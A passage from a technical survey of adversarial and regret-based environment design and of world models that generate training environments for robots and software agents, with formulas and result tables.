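|---|---|---|---|
| Winding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises return picks the walled-off maze, because a return of 0 is less than 0.2. The agent learns nothing there, since no action changes its return. A generator that maximises regret picks the winding maze. Once the agent earns 0.8 in it, the regret falls to 0.1, and the generator can get higher regret from another maze.

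The choice of score also affects which policy looks best. If the walled-off maze is possible, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so a policy that solves the winding maze perfectly ranks no higher than one that stands still. Worst-case regret distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the policy that solves the winding maze and 0.9 for the one that stands still.

Dennis and colleagues prove a more general version for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose, for example, that every failure earns 0 and every success earns between 0.6 and 1. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 0.4, while a policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 0.6 on it. If some policy can solve all the solvable tasks, minimising the largest regret therefore selects such a policy.

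### PAIRED adds a second agent

Measuring regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, trains a second agent to stand in for the best policy. The agent that matters is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and an adversary builds the levels. All three learn at the same time. The adversary and the antagonist try to raise

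$$\text{Regret} \approx U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is the return on the level, and the protagonist tries to lower it. If neither agent can reach the goal, the adversary scores zero. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, so the levels should get harder as the protagonist improves.

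Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on hand-designed mazes. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. An agent trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained on random layouts solved neither. They also let adversaries push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the return-minimising adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward dropped to zero and stayed there.

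This work started a field called unsupervised environment design, to which DRED, PLR and ACCEL also belong.

### Searching a known family of rewards

PAIRED's adversary learns by trial and error which layouts the agent struggles with. AdMRL, introduced in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), instead calculates how to change the task, which is possible when tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward formula is known.

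AdMRL learns one model of the dynamics for all tasks. When it receives the reward function of a new task, it trains a policy for that task inside the model. It therefore needs no meta-policy to infer the task from experience. Its objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\Big[\max_{\theta}\,\eta^*(\theta,\psi) - \eta^*\big(\hat\theta,\psi\big)\Big].$$

Here $\psi$ holds the parameters of the reward, such as a target speed, $\phi$ holds the weights of the dynamics model, and $\eta^*(\theta,\psi)$ is the real return of policy $\theta$ on task $\psi$. The policy $\hat\theta$ is the best one for the task according to the model. Lin and colleagues call the bracketed term the suboptimality gap, the regret caused by errors in the model. Training alternates between the model and the task.

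1. Train a new policy for the current task using only the model.
2. Run the policy in the real environment (a simulator, in the experiments), use the data to correct the model, and keep training until the policy is nearly optimal.
3. Compare the policies from steps 1 and 2, and change $\psi$ in the direction that widens the gap between them.
4. Return to step 1 with the new task.

The hard part is step 3, because a change in the task also changes the policy that the model would produce. Retraining the policy for every small change would take too long. Lin and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives the change directly:

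$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\psi} = -H^{-1}B.$$

$H$ holds the second derivatives of the model's return, $\hat\eta$, with respect to the policy's parameters, and $B$ holds its mixed derivatives with respect to the policy and the task. For example, if $\hat\eta = -(\theta-\psi)^2$, then $H$ is −2 and $B$ is 2, so the result is 1, which is correct because the best $\theta$ always equals $\psi$. A real policy has thousands of parameters, so AdMRL solves for the result approximately, without writing out the full matrix. It reuses data from step 2 and needs almost no extra samples.

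The experiments used simulated hopping, walking and four-legged robots with two or three target values for speed and height, and a cheetah robot whose reward has 18 parameters. AdMRL trained on 10 or 20 tasks with 0.4 or 0.8 million samples. The baselines trained on 150 tasks, PEARL with 2.5 million samples and MAML with 80 million. AdMRL earned higher returns than both, even before it collected any data on a test task. However, it had the test task's reward function, which neither baseline can use. Much of the reduction in samples also probably comes from learning a dynamics model.

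A better test of the adversary compares AdMRL with two versions of the same method that draw their 20 training tasks at random. Both random versions did well on moderate target speeds but poorly on extreme ones. AdMRL quickly began choosing extreme speeds for training and had a lower worst-case regret. It also had much lower regret when the ant was trained on target speeds up to 3 in each direction and tested on speeds up to 5. With only two parameters, a designer could have guessed that the extremes would be hardest. The search seems more useful for the cheetah, where 20 random tasks cannot cover 18 dimensions, and AdMRL again had a clear advantage.

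This approach requires a differentiable formula for the reward, a range for its parameters, and dynamics that stay the same across tasks. Lin and colleagues doubt that worst-case performance can be properly defined without a known family of rewards.

### A task distribution with a readable density

AdMRL's adversary proposes one task at a time, while the one in AR-MAML, by Wang and colleagues, reshapes a whole distribution over known task parameters. Its normalising flow starts with a task $\tau_0$ from a simple initial distribution $p_0$ and passes it through a series of invertible functions $g_1,\dots,g_M$. Because each function is invertible, the probability density of the resulting task $\tau_M$ has an exact formula:

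$$p_\phi(\tau_M) = \frac{p_0(\tau_0)}{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_M}.$$

Each $s_i$ is the absolute determinant of $g_i$'s matrix of derivatives, which is the factor by which $g_i$ scales volumes in the task space near that point. The density doubles where the flow squeezes a region to half its size.

Wang and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The learner leads by updating its weights $\theta$, and the generator follows by changing its own weights $\phi$ to make the updated learner do worse. In practice each takes one gradient step in turn, which only approximates a best response. The objective is

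$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\phi}\big[\text{loss}(\tau;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_0}\big[\ln p_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

The second term keeps the generator near the initial distribution by sharply lowering its score if it makes an originally common task very unlikely. Wang and colleagues start from a limit on the KL divergence, but because $\lambda$ is fixed, that limit contributes only a constant and has no effect on training. The designer therefore chooses how heavily to penalize moving away from the initial distribution, not a maximum distance.

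For sine waves, the generator's density is concentrated on amplitudes between 3 and 5 combined with phases between 0 and 1. For pendulums, the density is lower for heavy, long ones and light, short ones, which suggests that these pendulums move in ways that are easier to predict. The patterns are similar whether the initial distribution is uniform or normal.

AR-MAML had an average error of 0.405 on the sine waves its own generator favoured, compared with 0.492 to 0.548 for four other versions of MAML across the two initial distributions. The gap was much smaller on the pendulum (0.660 against 0.669 for the next best, with a uniform initial distribution).

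A high density doesn't necessarily mean a task is hard, though. With a normal initial distribution, all five methods had lower average errors on the generated sine waves than on the originals. MAML's error, for instance, fell from 0.578 to 0.496.

The generator also raises the learner's loss rather than its regret. This does little harm when the tasks are sine waves, because a perfect prediction has zero error on every one, but a distant goal lowers even the best robot's return. Wang and colleagues point out that some problems, such as learning to classify images from a few examples, have no known task parameters for the generator to work on.

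### Steering a diffusion model toward regret

A maze has too many parts for a designer to describe the useful variants with a few numbers. PAIRED uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that builds whole levels, but such generators can be unstable and tend to produce similar levels. PLR and ACCEL get more variety from random levels, but they have to run the agent on each one to learn whether it is useful. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADD, which is meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. ADD trains a diffusion model on random levels before the agent starts learning, then uses regret to guide the model's output.

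ADD looks for a distribution of levels $\Lambda$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Lambda}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,x)\big] + \frac{1}{\omega}H(\Lambda).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher for more varied distributions, and $\omega$ sets how much regret counts relative to variety. The best distribution has a simple form:

$$\Lambda(x) \propto \exp\big(\omega\,\text{Regret}(\pi,x)\big).$$

With $\omega = 3$, the winding maze in the earlier example would be about eight times as likely as the walled-off one, because $e^{3\times0.7}\approx 8.2$. Unsolvable levels therefore become rarer but don't disappear.

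Each time the diffusion model removes some noise from a level, ADD adds a push in the direction that raises the estimated regret. To calculate this direction, it trains a network called the environment critic to predict the distribution of returns that the agent would get on a given level. The regret estimate is

$$\text{average of the best fraction } \alpha \text{ of returns} \;-\; \text{average of all returns}.$$

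ADD uses the agent's best attempts in place of the best policy. After each round of training, the critic learns from the agent's latest results, while the diffusion model stays unchanged.

For the maze experiments, Chung and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 10 million random mazes, then trained each agent for 250 million steps and tested it on 12 mazes designed by people. ADD's agent solved 85% on average, compared with 72% for ACCEL. Without the push toward high-regret mazes, ADD's agent solved 63%, about the same as domain randomisation. PAIRED did 8% worse than domain randomisation, although it had done better in its original results.

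The comparison counts every step in the environment, including those that PLR and ACCEL use only to score levels. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's steps so that it made as many policy updates as ACCEL, it solved 72% and tied with ACCEL. ADD therefore does better in the mazes because it needs fewer steps per update, not because it learns more from each update.

The other benchmark was a two-legged robot on rough ground. ADD had the highest return on all six test terrains, with an average of 149.6. With half the training steps, it averaged 127.4 and beat PLR, the best of the earlier design methods. Random terrain was too hard for an untrained agent, and ADD's terrain became easier during training. Agents trained by the other methods mostly earned returns of zero or less on their training terrain.

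Chung and colleagues also steered the generator toward particular returns instead of regret. When they targeted the lowest return, the mazes had no path to the goal, which is also how a return-minimising adversary fails.

ADD needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and a large pool of random levels, but no examples of the tasks the agent will face, so nothing ensures that its levels resemble those tasks. Garcin and colleagues found with DRED that unguided generators can shift training away from the levels that matter.

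### What regret estimates miss

Supporters of these methods argue that agents learn more per sample from hard tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, gets little information about which actions are better. Random generators may also rarely produce the tasks that matter. For example, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door and never needs the key.

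This argument depends on knowing which tasks have high regret. As *TRACED* (2025) notes, the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so existing methods use substitutes for regret, commonly positive value loss and MaxMC. Positive value loss averages how much better than expected the agent does at each step, counting only the steps where it does better. MaxMC is the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level minus the critic's current estimate of the return. A third score, learnability, equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is highest for levels the agent solves half the time, and it is not an estimate of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels.

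A simple example shows where these scores fail. Suppose a level is solvable, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the critics correctly predict the agent's average return. The MaxMC values are averages over ten attempts, measured from the start of the level.

| Agent's success rate | True regret | ADD's estimate, if α = 0.1 | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
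| 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The estimates are accurate for levels the agent often solves but far too low for those it almost never solves, so a level that is too hard for now gets the same score as an impossible one. PAIRED has a similar problem when the antagonist also fails. Positive value loss has a different problem because it counts only results that are better than expected, and the agent usually does worse than expected on a hard level.

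Mead and colleagues propose a score that can learn from failed attempts. If $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$, then in an environment without randomness

$$\text{Regret} \ge \max_t\left[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right] - V(s_0).$$

Suppose the agent's estimated return is 0.1 at the start and 0.6 after it happens to pick up the key, but it then gets lost. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.5, because a better policy could have gone straight for the key. The score, called maximised negative advantage (MNA), averages such estimates over the whole attempt.

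The bound holds only if $V$ is correct. An overly optimistic critic could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels but also the hardest solvable ones.

MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes that require the key, PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates, but with MNA it was the best of the methods that replay random levels. Choosing levels by learnability also did poorly there. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because learnability depends only on whether the agent succeeds, not on what happens along the way.

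They also built a generator, DEGen, that creates each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the generator can receive a score for each part instead of one for the whole maze. DEGen did better than the replay methods in the key mazes, and by a wider margin when the training mazes grew from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21, but training took about four times as long. *PACE* (2026) describes the field moving from generating levels with an adversary to selecting them by how much the agent learns, but DEGen's results suggest that selection becomes less effective as levels get larger and random ones are less often useful.

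Other recent work changes how the generator chooses levels or what it can build. *SPADE* (2026) describes CENIE, a method that scores levels by how unfamiliar their situations are to the agent as well as by regret, and reports that the two measures work well together. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game.

### Predicting difficulty without running the agent

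Even a good score takes a lot of compute if the agent has to attempt every candidate task first. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduces MPTS, which trains a small generative model to predict the agent's loss on a task from its past results. In each round, the method draws a large pool of candidates, predicts their difficulty, and runs the agent only on those it selects. *Fast and Robust* builds on this by also favouring variety among the selected tasks.

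The predictions are always slightly out of date, because the model learns from results the agent produced before its latest update. Chung and colleagues mention the same problem with ADD's critic. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this delay can add an error proportional to the size of the update. The paper's model, ICRPM, takes the latest batch of results as input and learns to predict the next batch. If it captures the trend, the remaining error from the delay is proportional to the square of the update's size, so halving the update cuts that error to a quarter.

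The table shows average returns on the hardest tenth of tasks over ten runs. "Direct" means evaluating a batch of tasks and training on the worst.

| Task family | Ordinary training | Direct | MPTS | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reacher, position | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Lunar lander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
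| Ergo reacher | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

ICRPM beat MPTS in every family, though the difference is clear mainly for the lunar lander and the Ergo reacher, a robot arm. The walker results varied too much between runs to be sure of a difference. On the walker, ICRPM added 8% to the running time of ordinary training, compared with 34% for the direct method.

For these robots, the method selects the tasks with the lowest predicted returns, not the highest regret. It would therefore favor impossible tasks, so the designer has to choose a range of tasks that the agent can solve.

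Wen and colleagues use a different rule to train language models, selecting problems that the model is expected to solve about half the time. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles that combine given numbers to reach a target. It solved 55.7% of the harder test puzzles and 75.1% of the easier ones, compared with 51.1% and 73.8% when it trained on randomly chosen problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) draws a parallel between regret in environment design and learnability in the training of reasoning models.

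## Generating whole environments with large pretrained models

The generators in the earlier sections learn from the agent's own training tasks or vary the settings of its simulator, so they offer little practice with events that are in neither the tasks nor the simulator. A newer approach generates whole practice environments with a large model pretrained on a much wider range of video, 3D objects or text.

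The robotaxi company Waymo built its driving simulator on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports Waymo's claim that most simulation models in the industry train only on a company's own driving data, which limits them to what its cars have encountered. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so the simulator can show the driving software scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as an elephant, a tornado or snow on a road lined with palm trees.

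On this view, a shift can fall outside the support of the agent's training tasks and still be common in the pretrained model's data. For example, a car that has only driven in a desert has no data on snow, but a large video collection contains plenty.

### Three ways to build the environment

An action-conditioned video model predicts the next camera image from the recent images and the agent's latest action. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one in place of a simulator. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Training has four steps.

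1. Choose a starting image and an instruction, such as putting a carrot on a plate.
2. The policy outputs an action, and the video model generates the image that should follow. This repeats for up to 40 steps.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, checks the generated video and gives a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
4. The policy makes eight such attempts from the same start and learns by comparing them.

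The comparison gives attempt $k$, with reward $r_k$, the score

$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5, so the actions in the successful attempts become more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The starting policy therefore has to succeed now and then.

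The user creates a shifted variant by changing the starting image or the instruction. Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to add distracting objects to the table and wrote new instructions for objects already in the picture.

A 3D scene generator creates the scene, and an ordinary simulator handles the physics. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder". It returns a scene plan that lists the background, the objects to move, some distracting objects and how they are all arranged relative to one another. EmbodiedGen makes the 3D objects and assembles them, and GPT-4o then checks the result for physical plausibility and rejects scenes that would make the simulation unstable. The reward is simple because the simulator records every object's position,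 which can be used to check whether the pen is in the holder. A user can get a different scene by describing a different task or asking for more clutter.

Physics equations determine the next state in such a scene, as they do when a decoder supplies only the rewards. A generated cup might have an unrealistic shape, but it won't vanish when the gripper passes in front of it, as it could in a video model's output.

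Language models can simulate the environments of software agents, which send text (a command or a search query) and get text back. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces two models that do this, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other software. The prompt describes the starting state of the environment, such as the installed programs. The model receives the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, writes out its reasoning, and predicts what the real software would return.

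Here a user can ask for a variant in plain words. In one example from the paper, the instruction is to simulate a machine with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. Rewards come from a checklist of conditions that should hold at the end of the task, or from a comparison with a known answer.

### Robots that practise in a video model

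Sharma and colleagues tested their policy on real robot arms. They started with OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate recorded demonstrations. They then compared three ways to improve it: reinforcement learning in the video model, reinforcement learning in SIMPLER (a hand-built simulation of the same robot), and more imitation, with successful attempts from the video model added to the real demonstrations. The table shows success rates over about 50 attempts per task.

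| Real-robot task | Imitation only | More imitation, with imagined successes | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The policy practised none of the four tasks in the video model, so this is a test on new tasks, though with a familiar type of robot. The SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of these exact tasks and still did worse on three of them. In SIMPLER, the starting policy rarely finished any task except closing the drawer, so a reward only for finished tasks left too little difference between attempts to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore rewarded partial progress there, unlike in the video model, which may explain some of the gap.

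Imitating imagined successes raised the average success rate by less than one point, while trial and error in the same video model raised it by 39 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a policy that copies imagined successes may overfit to them and is more vulnerable to the video model's errors.

The evidence on requested shifts is weaker. Adding distracting objects to the training images raised success on held-out tasks from 74% to 78%. Adding four new instructions raised it to 81%, but so did adding five ordinary tasks from the original robot data. Sharma and colleagues measured all of these inside the video model, not on a robot, and the differences are small compared with the margins of error.

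They also tried training for one known scene. The policy received only the first image and the instruction for each of the four real tasks and practised from there in the video model. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) also uses feedback from a world model to improve a robot policy first trained by imitation. Average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, 13.7 points above the best alternative. The set of tasks was fixed, so these figures don't measure how well the robot would handle altered ones.

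### A world model that sets its own goal

A general model such as GPT-4o can misjudge whether a robot has succeeded. In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) instead get the reward from the world model itself. They train two video models. The first receives the robot's actions and predicts the next image. The second receives only the instruction and generates a video of the task going well, until it predicts that the task is complete. The last image of that video becomes the goal. At each step, the reward depends on how closely the current image resembles the goal, with an extra point when the first model predicts that the task is done.

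Both models learned from about 300,000 recordings made in ManiSkill, the physics simulator that Choi and colleagues also use. The recordings cover four tasks, such as pushing an object or placing it in a container. Tang and colleagues included clumsy attempts because a policy makes odd movements early in training, and the model has to predict their results too. They held out a fifth of the 80 scenes for testing policies. The table shows success rates in the simulator, averaged over the four tasks.

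| Policy | Training | Familiar scene | Unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | imitation | 48% | 9% |
| Small network | reinforcement learning in ManiSkill | 84% | 27% |
| Small network | reinforcement learning in the world model | 85% | 71% |
| OpenVLA | imitation | 64% | 42% |
| OpenVLA | reinforcement learning in ManiSkill | 93% | 57% |
| OpenVLA | reinforcement learning in the world model | 95% | 87% |

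In the familiar scene, training in the world model worked as well as training in the simulator it had learned from. In unseen scenes, training in the world model worked better, by 30 points for OpenVLA and 45 for the small network.

The comparison favours the world model, though, because policies trained in ManiSkill practised in a single scene, while those trained in the world model practised in that scene and several others. ManiSkill could have loaded the other scenes too, since the world model's data came from it. The experiment does show that practice in more scenes helps a great deal, and that a learned model can supply them without losing much accuracy. It provides little evidence about the value of knowledge from outside the simulator, because these models learned only from the simulator.

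The shifts are also mild. In one example, the robot trains on putting a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl, and is tested on putting the lemon in the bowl and the peach on the plate. Tang and colleagues did not use a real robot. Their generated videos stay stable for only about 300 frames, or 12 seconds at the frame rate of the training clips.

The shared reward also helped when one policy had to learn two tasks. With ManiSkill's two hand-written rewards, success at placing objects in a container rose, but success at moving them to a target fell from 78% to 63%. With the world model's reward, both success rates rose.

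### How many generated scenes a robot needs

Choi and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how variety in training scenes affects performance on unseen ones. They generated 100 scenes in which a robot arm has to pick up one object and put it on another, then trained policies on 1, 3, 10, 25 or 50 of them and tested each policy on 50 others. They repeated this with three different splits of the scenes. All the policies started from the same imitation-trained model, which succeeded in 9.6% of attempts on the unseen scenes.

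| Scenes in training | Success on training scenes | Success on unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Training in just one generated scene made the policy more than five times as successful in scenes it had never encountered, so much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning itself. Training in more scenes added another 25 points, and 25 scenes were enough to get nearly all of that gain.

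The figures in the middle column fall because every policy got the same amount of training, so with 50 scenes, each scene got a fiftieth of it. Choi and colleagues think the levelling-off after 25 scenes may have the same cause, and that with more compute it might start at a higher number of scenes. They did not test this because scaling the training with the number of scenes was too expensive.

A second set of tests used scenes from other sources. Success fell by more when the objects came from somewhere other than EmbodiedGen.

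| Test scenes | 1 training scene | Best result with more scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen EmbodiedGen scenes | 53.2% | 77.9% (50 scenes) |
| Three hand-designed scenes | 36.1% | 74.3% (100 scenes) |
| Scans of real household objects | 42.3% | 62.7% (25 scenes) |
| Objects from another 3D generator | 42.7% | 63.3% (50 scenes) |

The policies had therefore partly specialised in the look of one generator's output. Training on hand-designed scenes generalised even less well. A policy trained on the three hand-designed scenes succeeded in 96.7% of attempts there, but in only 38.4% with objects from the other 3D generator. Policies trained on three EmbodiedGen scenes succeeded in 50.0% of attempts on the same test.

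Choi and colleagues tested a policy trained on all 100 scenes on a real robot. It succeeded in 75% of attempts across 12 real scenes, with ten attempts in each, compared with 21.7% for the imitation policy. Execution failures, such as missing or dropping an object, fell from 66.7% of attempts to 18.3%. Some scenes contained objects that were absent from training. Successes rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 attempts with a screwdriver, and from 2 to 5 when the robot had to stack teacups.

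The robot never ran a policy trained on only one or a few scenes, so it's unclear how much of the real-world gain came from the variety of scenes and how much from reinforcement learning in general. Apart from small random changes to lighting, camera position and the like, the training varied only backgrounds and objects. Choi and colleagues list other skills, other robots and changes in how objects behave as questions for later work.

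### Choosing which imagined episodes to practise

A generator that can produce endless episodes will produce many that teach the agent little. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) apply the replay method PLR to episodes from a world model. They train a separate diffusion model for each of seven Procgen games, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels of that game, rather than using a large pretrained model.

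Each imagined episode begins with a real recorded image. The agent acts, the diffusion model generates the next image, and separate networks predict the reward and whether the game has ended. There's no simulator to adjust, so an imagined "level" is just a starting image and a number of steps, between 5 and 22. Half the time, the method picks both at random. Otherwise it replays a level that scored well on positive value loss, the regret substitute described in the previous section.

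Güzel and colleagues tested the agents on new levels in the real games. The table shows returns averaged over three training runs. For each game, the first results column gives the return of the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random episodes | World model, chosen episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
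| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Training on random imagined episodes was no better overall than learning directly from the recordings. Choosing the episodes with a curriculum raised returns by 16% to 41% over random ones. In CoinRun, the curriculum used episodes of ordinary length for about the first 4 million of the 5 million training steps, then much longer ones.

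The test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, so these results concern memorisation rather than a real distribution shift. Güzel and colleagues hope the same method will work with large pretrained world models, which they say nobody had yet shown to be useful for training general agents. World-Gymnast came closer to that a few months later, but it chooses its starting images without a curriculum.

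### Software agents in simulated workplaces

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports three experiments in which a language model replaces the real software during training. In each experiment, the final test runs outside the simulation.

The simplest experiment tests the simulator's breadth with OpenClaw, an agent that handles tasks such as email, scheduling and file management. The simulator had not learned from this domain. The researchers took the starting state and the user's request from each of a small number of real OpenClaw sessions, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. An agent with 35 billion parameters practised in these environments and then took two tests of similar work.

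| Simulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general language model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The general model had broad knowledge, but practice in its simulations hardly helped. The gains came from practice in simulations by a model trained specifically to predict what software returns.

The second experiment adds deliberate shifts and uses agents that call outside tools such as databases and note-taking programs. In the controlled version, the simulator follows instructions to produce occasional errors, split results over several pages or leave out information so that the agent has to ask again. The instructions also specify what the tools should contain at the end if the agent succeeds.

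| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulated, no control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulated, with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

*Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the uncontrolled version's failure to a lack of grounding, meaning that the simulator had too little information to give faithful answers. The control instructions supply some of that information as well as adding difficulties, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from practising on errors and how much from a more consistent simulator. The gain was also uneven across MCPMark, where scores rose by 18 points on note-taking tasks and 19 on database tasks but did not change on GitHub tasks.

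In the third experiment, agents learned to search the web in fictional worlds. The researchers built 1,000 of these worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. They ran queries on the database to get answers and then wrote questions to match. The agent could not answer from memory, because the facts were made up, and it could not mistake them for knowledge about the real world.

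On WideSearch, a test of filling in tables with information from the real web, the 35-billion-parameter agent's score for individual table cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The score of a 397-billion-parameter agent rose from 70.1 to 74.0. The search skills the agents learned in the fictional worlds evidently carried over to real pages.

The small agent also did better than a copy trained with a live search engine, which reached 45.6 over the same first 60 training steps. The simulator was told to return search summaries that hinted at the answer without giving it, so its agent learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4. Real summaries often contained the answer, and the agent trained on them dropped to 1.5. The researchers could presumably have shortened the live engine's summaries too, but they report no such comparison. The result therefore supports making practice harder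 in a chosen way more than it supports simulation itself.

Learning to predict how an environment responds may help an agent even without practice in it. When the researchers trained an agent only to predict what software would return, its score on Claw-Eval rose from 53.6 to 64.9, even though the training data included neither OpenClaw nor anything like it. This agent started from a different version of the model than the agent in the breadth experiment did, so the two gains are not comparable.

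### Rehearsing rare events

Companies have moved quickly to offer interactive worlds for this kind of training. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Google DeepMind's successor to Genie 3 on October 27, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, a user can type a change while the world is running, such as different weather or an extra person, and the scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. DeepMind lists training environments for robots and agents among the model's uses. news.at's *Genie 4* adds that companies should be able to simulate rare situations for which they have almost no real data.

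So far this is mostly a prospect. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. It adds that such worlds could also train SIMA, DeepMind's game-playing agent. According to news.at, DeepMind lists complex physics and spatial accuracy among the remaining weaknesses, and both matter more to a robot than to a player. A generated world also has no built-in reward, so an agent that trains in one still needs a separate source of reward, such as GPT-4o's verdicts in World-Gymnast.

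Waymo's simulator is further along because it has one purpose. It generates both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements the cars rely on. Engineers can request a variant by changing what the car did in a recorded drive, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other drivers, or by describing the weather or a whole scene in words. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The Decoder notes that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether training on simulated scenes such as tornadoes makes the cars safer.

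Other companies offer parts of the same thing. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a video world in which the user sets the physical rules as well as the scenery, and mentions robotics as one application. Joshi (2026), in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, presents open models, which outside researchers can run themselves. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that starts from one physical task and turns it into many controllable simulated versions for training and testing.

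### Breadth and relevance

A generator can produce a huge variety of environments without producing the ones that matter. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for generating many environments but also present the case against it. Agents may overfit to quirks of the synthetic worlds and not improve in real ones. Data from real platforms may be more useful. Many products also run in one stable setting, where a specialist is good enough and adding more goals is more useful than adding more environments.

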